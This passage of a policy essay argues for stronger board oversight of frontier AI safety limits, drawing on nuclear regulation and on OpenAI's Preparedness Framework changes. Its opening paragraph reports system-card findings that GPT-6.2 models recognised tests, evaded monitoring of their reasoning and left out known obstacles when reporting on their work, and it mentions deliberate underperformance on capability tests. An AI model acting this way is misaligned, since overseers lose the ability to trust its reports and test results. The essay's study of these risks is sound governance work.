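Limits based on test scores are the easiest to game, and the model itself may do some of the gaming. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Both GPT-6.2 models also left out known obstacles more often when reporting on their work. A model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested can stay within a limit on unauthorised actions and still be unsafe.

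A company can rely more on facts that a model can't hide by behaving well, such as whether a connection opened, whether a monitor was running and how many minutes passed before someone stopped a run. If a model deliberately underperforms on capability tests, OpenAI's framework requires staff to find a way around the problem or assume the model's true ability is at the high end of the plausible range. Directors could apply the same caution to alignment tests by treating signs that a model recognised a test as a reason against release.

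People can game limits based on plain facts too. At Davis-Besse, the limit on leaks through the reactor vessel never triggered because staff blamed the leakage on fittings. An AI researcher who wants to keep a run going could describe an outside connection as a logging error. Internal auditors should check a sample of alerts that staff dismissed as false, and outside assessors could repeat the check.

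Limits can also become outdated. A reactor's limits can last for decades because the plant changes slowly. OpenAI's framework promises a review at least once a year, yet in September 2026 the framework was 17 months old. Directors could have each limit expire after, say, six months, and require renewal before any model reaches a higher threshold. If they didn't renew a limit, the activity it covered would stop. Management would then have a strong reason to bring a new version to the committee on time. Under the present framework, development can continue when a review is late.

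The hardest objection to answer is that management can rewrite the limits, as OpenAI did in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. The new version allowed a "high" risk with suitable precautions, and OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. That last change lets the least careful company loosen the others' limits. Even if another plant were running without a backup generator, the NRC would not let a utility do the same.

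OpenAI might reply that the old limit was written when models were weaker, and that a company that never released a powerful model would leave the market to rivals with worse safeguards. Some loosening may well be right, as it was when the NRC gave many plants more time to repair a generator. But those utilities had to submit their analysis to the NRC, which could have rejected it.

SB 53 helps only a little. It requires a large developer to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but it doesn't require anyone's approval. It also holds OpenAI to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is narrower than its Preparedness Framework and, according to Not For Private Gain, omits the promise to stop development at the Critical level.

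A stricter procedure would require the SSC to approve any loosening in writing, publish the old and new wording side by side, and wait 30 days before the change took effect. Directors could still approve a bad change, especially if most of them also sit on the company's board, but outside assessors and the attorney general would have a month to object before the company released a model under the new limit.
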